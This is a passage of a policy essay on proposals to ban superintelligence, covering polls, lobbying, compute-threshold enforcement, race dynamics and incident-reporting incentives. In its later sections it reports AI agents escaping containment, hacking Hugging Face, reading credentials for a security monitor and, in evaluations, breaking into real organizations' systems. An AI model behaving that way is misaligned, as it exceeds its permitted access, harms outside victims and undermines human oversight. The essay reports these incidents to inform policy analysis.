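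Some critics worry, conversely, that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly American and some British. Participants read five headlines about either existential risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none.

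The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people considered more likely than a catastrophe throughout. In one experiment, people who had read about extinction seemed to rate the impact of present harms slightly lower, but a later, larger experiment did not replicate this.

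Hoes and Gilardi are political scientists with no evident stake in the answer, and their study is by far the largest of these. It is good evidence that worrying about extinction doesn't make people worry less about other problems. Legislatures and newspapers could still be distracted, though, because their time is limited. The article also doesn't report whether the people who became more worried wanted stricter laws.

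### A ban or safeguards

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which studies public opinion on AI, made 1,007 likely American voters choose between pairs of policies. It published the results in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). In September the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the plan that Sanders and Casar had just announced, as Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports. The main results were:

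| Pollster | Ban | Alternative | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute | Same ban | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| AI Policy Institute | Ban on local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| AI Policy Institute | Same ban | Data centres with safeguards | 38% | 47% |
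| Data for Progress | Pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence | None (support or oppose) | 68% | 25% |

A ban is much more popular than doing nothing but much less popular than safety standards. Support for a ban on local data centres fell by 19 points, or a third, when the alternative included safeguards. If zero-risk bias were strong here, the ban should have kept more of its supporters. But the safeguards included help for workers, such as retraining, as well as safety rules, so some people may have switched because they were concerned about jobs.

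The first ban in the table would have stopped every system more powerful than today's until research proved such systems safe, which covers far more than superintelligence. The poll therefore can't show whether voters would prefer standards for all advanced AI or a ban on superintelligence alone, and voters could reasonably want both.

People may also object more to the word "ban" than to the policy itself. In the same poll, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, which amounts to a conditional ban. If everyone answered both questions, at least 48 percent (82 + 66 − 100) agreed with that statement and also preferred standards to a ban. The 82 percent is probably too high, because people tend to agree with sensible-sounding statements when offered no alternative. But even if the true figure were much lower, many people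 would still reject a ban by name and accept something close to one.

Voters don't seem to object to goals just because they are absolute. Eighty-six percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, which is as absolute as Burnham's demand that humans always keep control. They seem to prefer an absolute goal that would let AI development continue.

The AI Policy Institute has a stake in these results. In its *New Polling*, an officer of its sister group, the AI Policy Network, uses another of the institute's polls to call for "AI legislation now". A finding that voters want regulation but not a ban suits both groups. The institute did publish its full question wording, which makes its choices easier to check.

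Data for Progress found support for the Sanders and Casar plan in both parties, including 63 percent of Republicans. But its question combined a pause with a ban and offered no alternative policy. A late September survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked only about building superintelligence. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58 percent opposed companies building it, and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Opposition to building superintelligence was therefore 10 points lower than the 68 percent support for the plan. The samples and wording differ, but some of the plan's supporters may have cared mainly about the pause.

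Support for a ban depends on what its opponents offer instead. While the alternative is no federal law, Sanders can fairly claim that a majority of voters support a ban. If Republican leaders or AI companies supported mandatory testing, many of those voters would probably prefer that.

### The radical flank effect

People who demand a ban may still achieve something when safeguards win instead, if their demand is the reason anyone offers safeguards. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect, in which a radical group changes how much support the moderates in its movement get. The effect is positive if the radicals make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, and negative if they discredit the whole movement. Herbert Haines, who popularized the term, found in 1984 that donations to moderate American civil rights groups had grown as more radical groups became prominent in the 1960s,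 though the donors may also have been reacting to the events that produced the radicals.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested the effect in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). In two online experiments, 2,772 people read about a moderate group and a second group in the same animal rights or climate movement. The researchers separated the second group's agenda (how much it wanted to change) from its tactics (how it pursued that change). When the second group used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence, people saw the moderate group as less radical and supported it more. A radical agenda did not have this effect.

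A ban on superintelligence is a radical agenda, but Sanders, Sobel and ControlAI pursue it through bills and meetings, so on this evidence their campaign will probably do little to make safeguards look moderate. The experiments do not justify violence either, because they measured opinions just after people had read a short description and did not capture any crackdown or lasting backlash.

Data centres offer a possible counterexample. In late 2025, Sanders became the first member of Congress to support a moratorium on building them, and most Democrats who gave an opinion at the time rejected the idea. By August 2026, candidates across the political spectrum wanted state-level pauses, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). A radical agenda pursued through conventional tactics may have shifted the debate in this case. But many voters disliked data centres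 for their own reasons, and might have moved the candidates without Sanders. The candidates also adopted a smaller version of the radical demand rather than a moderate alternative to it. It is too early to tell whether calls to ban superintelligence will shift the debate, since Axios described Sanders in September as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

### What British lawmakers signed

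ControlAI began approaching British parliamentarians in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. By 5 May 2026 it had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures on a statement about AI, according to an assessment co-written by lgonza, a member of Torchbearer Community. Ninety-three of the signatories sat at Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About half of the politicians who met ControlAI without already supporting its campaign went on to sign.

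The statement's first sentence is about the risk of human extinction. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls that the staffers and MPs who first saw it predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The statement also warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. But its only request is for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which the government had already promised.

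These lawmakers were willing to endorse an alarming message together with a moderate demand. Politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who don't, so ControlAI could not expect to persuade half of Parliament this way. Still, 125 signatures are good evidence that talk of extinction need not put people off, at least when they can ask questions about it.

Lawmakers who signed the statement were not endorsing the ban that ControlAI wants. García Martínez, who leads its work with parliamentarians, says the group first tried to make the danger widely known, then began arguing for a ban. By September more than 70 MPs and peers had asked for one, compared with the 93 who had signed the milder statement by May. The request for a ban was newer, which may partly explain the gap.

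lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged its recruitment among the fastest. It gained about 94 supporters a year, against about 45 for Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill. But the ranking depends on whom one counts. Only about half of the 93 at Westminster were MPs, which works out at roughly 35 MPs a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. It also had famous backers and a public that already agreed with it, whereas ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament and a subject that many lawmakers had never considered.

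The assessment is not independent. Some of ControlAI's staff founded Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI, and ControlAI commented on a draft. The assessment discloses all this and ends by recommending that donors give ControlAI more money. Some of its figures are less flattering than one might expect. For example, British supporters had sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, but the assessment credits these with only five to ten signatures, or at least 1,000 emails per signature.

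Turning signatures into law is much harder. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, another of the eight campaigns, persuaded 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion and about 200,000 people to write to their MPs. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act three and a half years after the campaign began. By May 2026, ControlAI's supporters had produced two debates in the House of Lords and a proposed amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment, which Sobel drafted with ControlAI's help, would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency. The Commons had not yet considered it. Like the statement, it proposed a safeguard rather than a ban.

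ControlAI had mostly spoken to backbench MPs and peers, while AI companies went to ministers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the industry, and about one with ControlAI, according to lgonza's assessment. Ministers routinely meet companies, so this doesn't prove that lobbying blocked a law, but the British bill does lack ministers' support.

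## Which lessons carry over to AI

If a ban on superintelligence won enough support to become law, it would still have to work. The earlier campaigns suggest six conditions that help to decide whether an absolute goal is a good idea:

| Condition | Smallpox | Polio | Illegal drugs | Terrorism | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear end state | Yes: no cases, then no vaccination | Yes, but vaccination continues for years | No: demand remains | No: new groups can form | No: the knowledge remains |
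| Detecting violations | Easy: a visible rash | Hard: most infections are silent | Easier for fields than for laboratories | Hard for small plots | Easier for large data centres than for better algorithms |
| Opponents who adapt | None | None, but the vaccine virus can become dangerous | Yes | Yes | Yes: developers, and perhaps the AI itself |
| Weakest link | One country can reinfect others | The same | Remaining suppliers profit | One cell can carry out an attack | One developer may be enough |
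| Cost of one failure | An outbreak | An outbreak | Usually small | From a few deaths to a nuclear explosion | Possibly permanent and worldwide |
| Harm from the remedy | Rare vaccine deaths | Thousands paralysed after the 2016 switch | Poverty and killings | Wars | Lost benefits, and a risk of war or concentrated power |

An absolute goal for superintelligence would be unusually hard for governments to achieve, but very valuable if they succeeded. Counting the favourable cells in each column wouldn't settle the matter, because one very large drawback can outweigh everything else in the column.

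### How long inspectors could enforce a ban

Smallpox eradication was so valuable because it let countries stop vaccinating. A ban on superintelligence would still need enforcement after every developer had complied, since the chips and research papers would still exist. In public health terms, this would be elimination, which takes ongoing work, rather than eradication. Enforcement could end only if someone learned to build these systems safely.

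Large training runs are the easiest part of AI development to monitor. They need thousands of specialized chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. The closest parallel in drug control is fentanyl, where pressure on a few chemical suppliers may have done more than crop spraying did.

But better algorithms and data keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given ability, a trend Epoch AI calls software progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computation needed falls about sixfold each year. Suppose a forbidden system would take 10²⁶ operations to train today. MIRI's proposed treaty would not monitor training runs below 10²² operations, and at that rate developers could train the system below this threshold in about five years.

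MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates much faster gains, of 16 to 60 times a year, which would cut the five years to between two and just over three. The estimate depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, that used a lot of computing power for what they could do, which made later models look very efficient. It also measures how quickly developers catch up with a model that already exists. If the ban held, there would be no superintelligence to catch up with, so the slower rate is probably the better guide.

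A limit on computing might also slow algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that investment in computing feeds algorithmic progress, and derives that AI abilities grow in proportion to that investment. On that model, inspectors would have longer than five years. But the model rules out AI systems that improve themselves rapidly without more chips, which is what many supporters of a ban fear most.

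Inspectors may also need to watch inference, the computing that a trained model uses when it runs, because many models can solve harder problems with more of it. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked for precedents in finance, pharmaceuticals and aviation and called the combined lessons "sobering".

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to control. A regulator can order a company to stop selling a model, but nobody can recall copies already on private computers. Restricting these models can also hurt defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese model running on its own machines, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026).

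The same attack showed that AI systems can interfere with the people monitoring them, which smallpox could not do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into OpenAI's systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool.

### The case for aiming at zero

Even a small yearly risk adds up. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is p and stays the same, the chance of at least one in n years is:

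1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

As in the example of containing terrorism, a 1 percent yearly risk becomes about 39 percent over 50 years, and a 0.1 percent yearly risk becomes about 5 percent. To keep the 50-year risk below 1 percent, a government would have to hold the yearly risk to about 0.02 percent, or one in 5,000.

If the catastrophe is human extinction, even a risk of 0.1 percent a year is terrible. With about 8 billion people alive, that is an expected 8 million deaths a year, at least four times as many as smallpox was causing when the intensified eradication campaign began. Someone without zero-risk bias could still think this risk worth a lot of effort to prevent.

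Extinction also allows no second attempt. *Beyond Training* notes that aviation accepts some failures and invests heavily in learning from each one. That works because investigators can study the wreckage after a crash and other aircraft can be fixed. Sri Lanka could try again to eliminate malaria decades after it came back, and donors could set another deadline for eradicating polio. If people permanently lost control of a superintelligence, nobody would be able to apply the lesson.

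However, the arithmetic holds only if the risk stays constant. If it starts at 1 percent and safety research halves it every year, the total risk over all future years is only about 2 percent. Cumulative risk is therefore a reason to reduce the yearly risk quickly, and a reason to stop development only if the risk can't fall fast enough while development continues. Many supporters of a ban believe it can't, because they expect AI abilities to grow faster than people's ability to control them.

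### The case against

Vice President Cheney's one percent doctrine was also based on a small chance of a terrible loss. Similar reasoning helped justify the invasion of Iraq, which turned out not to have the weapons Cheney had worried about.

Enforcing a ban could itself cause a catastrophe. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.5 percent a year and a worldwide ban would cut it to 0.1 percent. Over 50 years, the total falls from 22 percent to 5 percent. But some countries might comply only under threat, and some of those have nuclear weapons. If enforcement adds a 0.2 percent yearly chance of nuclear war, the 50-year chance of either catastrophe is 14 percent, which is still better than having no ban. If it adds 0.5 percent, the chance is 26 percent and the ban has made the world more dangerous. (A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so someone who cares mainly about extinction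 might still prefer the ban.)

An incomplete ban could also be worse than not trying, as the polio vaccine switch was when it got rid of most but not all of the virus. If careful companies obeyed the ban and a reckless one didn't, the reckless one might build a superintelligence first.

It also matters who would run the inspections. An agency that could enter any data centre and shut it down would have a great deal of power, and a government that controlled it might exempt its own projects. Hobson and Corry (2023) ask in *Existential security* whether policies made in the name of human survival would safeguard humanity or "globalise" power.

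Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, worry that talk of extinction narrows the range of policies people consider. They compared three texts, by MIRI, by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster AI development, and by DAIR, an institute that studies AI's present harms. They concluded that all three kinds of story tend to make AI's future look predetermined, and that the extinction story favours centralized control. Three texts are little evidence about what governments will do. The charge of determinism also seems unfair to MIRI, which campaigns for a ban because it thinks people can still stop.

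Supporters of a ban have a good answer on the one percent doctrine, because the calculations above don't treat a small chance as a certainty and they include the danger of the response. On concentrated power, supporters can say that whoever controlled a superintelligence would be far more powerful than any inspector.

Opponents can reply that every probability in those calculations is a guess, and that a long period without a catastrophe would barely test them. They can also argue that AI might reduce other dangers, such as pandemics, so a ban could harm people even if it never leads to a war.

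The case for a ban depends heavily on whether the United States and China would both join willingly. If they did, enforcement would mostly mean watching companies and weaker states, and the risk of nuclear war would be low. If one had to coerce the other, the case would be much weaker.

### How a shared threat becomes a race

The political scientist Nathan Sears wrote a doctoral dissertation on why great powers so often fail to unite against threats to everyone. Sears compared the attempt to control atomic energy in the 1940s, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014.

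Leaders can describe a danger as a threat to humanity, which encourages cooperation, or as a threat to their nation, which makes a rival's progress look like the main problem. Sears argued that cooperation fails when fear of the rival outweighs fear of the shared danger. This is more likely when the balance of power is unstable, when influential groups at home benefit from describing the danger as a national threat, and when leaders believe that description.

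The theory fits the failure of the Baruch Plan well. But of the three cases, only the one on biological weapons led to a treaty, and the United States had already given those weapons up. The treaty may have succeeded because the great powers lost little by signing it, whatever story their leaders told. That may not hold for AI, which is far more useful to governments than biological weapons.

The claim that superintelligence could kill everyone can support either a ban or a race to build it. A government has a strong reason to ban a system that could overpower every army on Earth, and an equally strong reason to get it first. Campaigners can't fully control which conclusion a president draws from their warning.

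Waiting may not make it easier to agree on limits for AI. The political scientist Florian Rabitz argues that countries struggle to cooperate on a new technology because they are uncertain about it and have very unequal abilities to develop it. These obstacles shrink with time, but meanwhile industries and armies come to depend on the technology. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) describes how this happened with nuclear weapons. Relying on them is likely to lead to catastrophe in the long run, but governments keep them because they seem to make war less frequent. The good time to agree on limits for AI, if there is one, may therefore be short.

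Governments also mean different things by "AI safety". *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) analysed which words appeared near each other in official texts from 2023 to 2025. "Safety" was most closely associated with health in EU documents, with robustness and reliability in American ones, and with stability in Chinese ones. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments struggle to coordinate because they are regulating different things under the same name.

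The differences are interesting, but the conclusion goes too far. The American texts include an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so they are a poor guide to current policy. Countries with very different ideas can also still agree on something inspectors can count. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear bombs in the atmosphere without sharing a philosophy of security. This is a reason to write an AI treaty about chips, training runs or specific abilities, and to keep the word "safety" out of its main obligations.

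A race can weaken modest safeguards as well as bans. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) says the argument that a country must give up AI regulation to stay ahead of its rivals works only if a lead lasts, regulation slows companies down a lot, and being ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. The first assumption looks weak because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months.

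Abiri's evidence on the second assumption is less convincing because much of the research on regulation and innovation is about pollution rules, and developing a clean engine is not much like developing a frontier model. A supporter of racing could also argue that a lead of a few months would be decisive if AI began to improve itself quickly. Even then, a country that is six months ahead could spend three weeks on safety tests and keep most of its lead, whereas an open-ended pause could use up the whole lead unless its rival paused too.

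### Who gains power after a shock

Some AI safety researchers see a warning in how the United States came to invade Iraq. George W. Bush ran for president in 2000 promising a "humble" foreign policy and criticizing nation-building. A group of conservatives had been calling for Saddam Hussein's removal since the late 1990s, and some of them got senior posts in the new administration but did not dominate it. Iraq had nothing to do with the 9/11 attacks, but the attacks made hostile states and weapons of mass destruction seem much more frightening. The people who already wanted an invasion had a plan that suited those fears.

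On this view, a disaster strengthens whichever group is close to power and seems to have been broadly right, so the response can extend beyond the disaster itself. If an AI system helped terrorists make a biological weapon, the result might be a ban on superintelligence, although that is quite a different problem. A government might equally respond by taking over the leading AI companies and racing against China.

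Early reactions to the Hugging Face attack fit this pattern, as each party found support for something it already wanted. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the incident "proves a point we've long believed", that AI safety needs openness and broad access to AI. OpenAI argued that models with advanced hacking skills could help defenders, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. Supporters of Sanders's bill took the attack as evidence for a ban.

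The analogy has limits. It treats the Iraq war as the choice of a small elite, but a Gallup poll in November 2001 already found that 74 percent of Americans favoured sending troops to remove Saddam Hussein. Shocks also don't always lead to drastic action. COVID-19 killed hundreds of times as many Americans as 9/11 did, but it didn't lead to anything like a war on pandemics.

Iraq also shows that it is very hard for a country to prove it has no forbidden weapons once its enemies assume it is hiding them. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, and they found no active weapons programme, but the United States invaded four months later. A country accused of building a secret superintelligence could face the same problem, and under an absolute ban its accusers would tolerate less uncertainty.

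Campaigners and officials can prepare by working out detailed policies before a disaster, though that may not be enough. The State Department ran a large project to plan for post-Saddam Iraq, but the Pentagon, which took charge of the occupation, largely ignored it.

### Would punishing every failure hide the next one?

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The tests were hacking exercises in which Claude was told that it had no internet access, but it had access because of a mistake.

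In one case Claude published a malicious software package, which 15 real computers downloaded and ran in about an hour. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organizations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed nothing. Axios reports that Meta later disclosed something similar.

One company's honesty led at least one other to look for its own failures. A rule that punished every escape would have given Anthropic a good reason not to look, because a company that had never checked its records could truthfully have said it knew of no incidents.

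The first accounts were incomplete, though. OpenAI later confirmed that its models had broken into accounts on four services, according to Fortune (2026), and it turned out to have missed warning signs weeks before the attack. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. But when researchers later edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, and Anthropic called the behaviour "misaligned", though narrow in scope.

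In October the EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information because it considered their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is officially still assessing the companies' replies and that its planned formal investigations could slip to January.

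Both companies made their July disclosures before the Commission could fine them, so those disclosures are weak evidence of how open companies will be when honesty could cost them money.

Suppose a company has yearly sales of $40 billion, so the maximum EU fine of 3 percent is $1.2 billion. If outsiders discover one in ten hidden incidents, and the Commission then imposes the full fine, hiding an incident costs $120 million on average. Reporting it is cheaper only if the fine for a reported incident is below $120 million. The Commission can't raise the penalty for hiding above the cap, so it has to set lower fines for reported incidents or get better at finding hidden ones. The example leaves out lawsuits, whistleblowers and damage to the company's reputation.

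*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) also warns that penalties meant to improve AI safety can select for hidden misbehaviour. It cites a news report from late September that said OpenAI's agents had escaped again and the company was pausing training for a second time.

Legal duties to report don't fill the gap. California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but according to LawAI, a legal research institute, three of the four categories require actual harm, and it is far from clear that the Hugging Face attack qualified. According to the AI Incident Database, which has collected reports for eight years, companies are often in the best position to document incidents but avoid doing so because a record of harm can help people sue them.

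European aviation law requires people to report and protects those who do, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) offers this combination as a model for AI. As of August, the main industry scheme for AI was much weaker. TinyFish describes it as a draft that offers no protection from penalties and would send reports to the industry alliance itself rather than to an independent body.

Copying aviation's anonymous incident reporting would only partly work. Removing names protects pilots because there are hundreds of thousands of them, but only a few companies train frontier models, and many people could guess which one had reported the escape of a thousand agents. Protection for AI companies would have to be a promise of leniency, and it should have exceptions. A company that promptly reports an escape deserves leniency for the escape, but not for ignoring weeks of warnings or telling the victims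 late. If the Commission's investigations end in fines, its explanation of what the fines are for will matter a good deal to the next company deciding whether to report a problem in its records.

### Choices for an AI goal

A government could adopt an absolute aim, such as Burnham's demand that humans always keep control, and set interim targets toward it. What a target measures matters more than how ambitious it sounds. A target for fewer reported escapes would give companies a reason not to look for them. A target for faster detection would have less of this problem. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice its agents' escape, and Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest incidents, so a government might require that by the end of 2027 companies find and report any escape within a day. It should consult the companies and their critics first, which Sweden failed to do with its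 first road-safety target.

Targets based on computing need regular adjustment. At the sixfold yearly gain, California's cutoff of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two to keep covering equally capable models. By then it would cover many more developers, most of them harmless. Tests of what a model can do are a better long-term basis for the rules, and the amount of computing used is an easy way to decide which models to test first.

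Stopping rules should cover both training and pauses. A company needs to know in advance which test results or incidents would make it halt training, and a government that imposes a pause needs to say what evidence would end it. The condition in the Sanders and Casar bill concerns staffing and rules. A better one would be that independent testers had failed to make a system evade shutdown over a stated number of attempts and a stated period. The government should also decide beforehand what it will do if another country breaks an agreement, just as the planners of polio eradication should have decided what to do if the vaccine switch failed.

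Whoever measures progress should not gain from a good result, as with vaccination surveys. *Beyond Training* warns about regimes in which the same actors play several roles. Anthropic was arranging for the evaluation organization METR to review its July incidents with access to all the transcripts. This arrangement was a good start, but it was voluntary, and a company could decline next time. Regulators could require such access and search a random sample of test records themselves.

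Reviews need fixed dates, and for AI they need to be frequent because limits on computing go out of date quickly. Many laws force a review by expiring on a set date, but this would be risky for a ban on superintelligence, because a deadlocked legislature could end the ban by doing nothing. A law without an expiry date stays in force when the legislature is deadlocked, as Congress's 2001 authorization of force has. For a harm that nobody could undo, it seems better to keep the ban until lawmakers vote to end it, and to require them to vote on whether to do so every year or two. Restrictions on today's models could reasonably expire unless lawmakers renew them, because a mistake there would usually be easier to correct.
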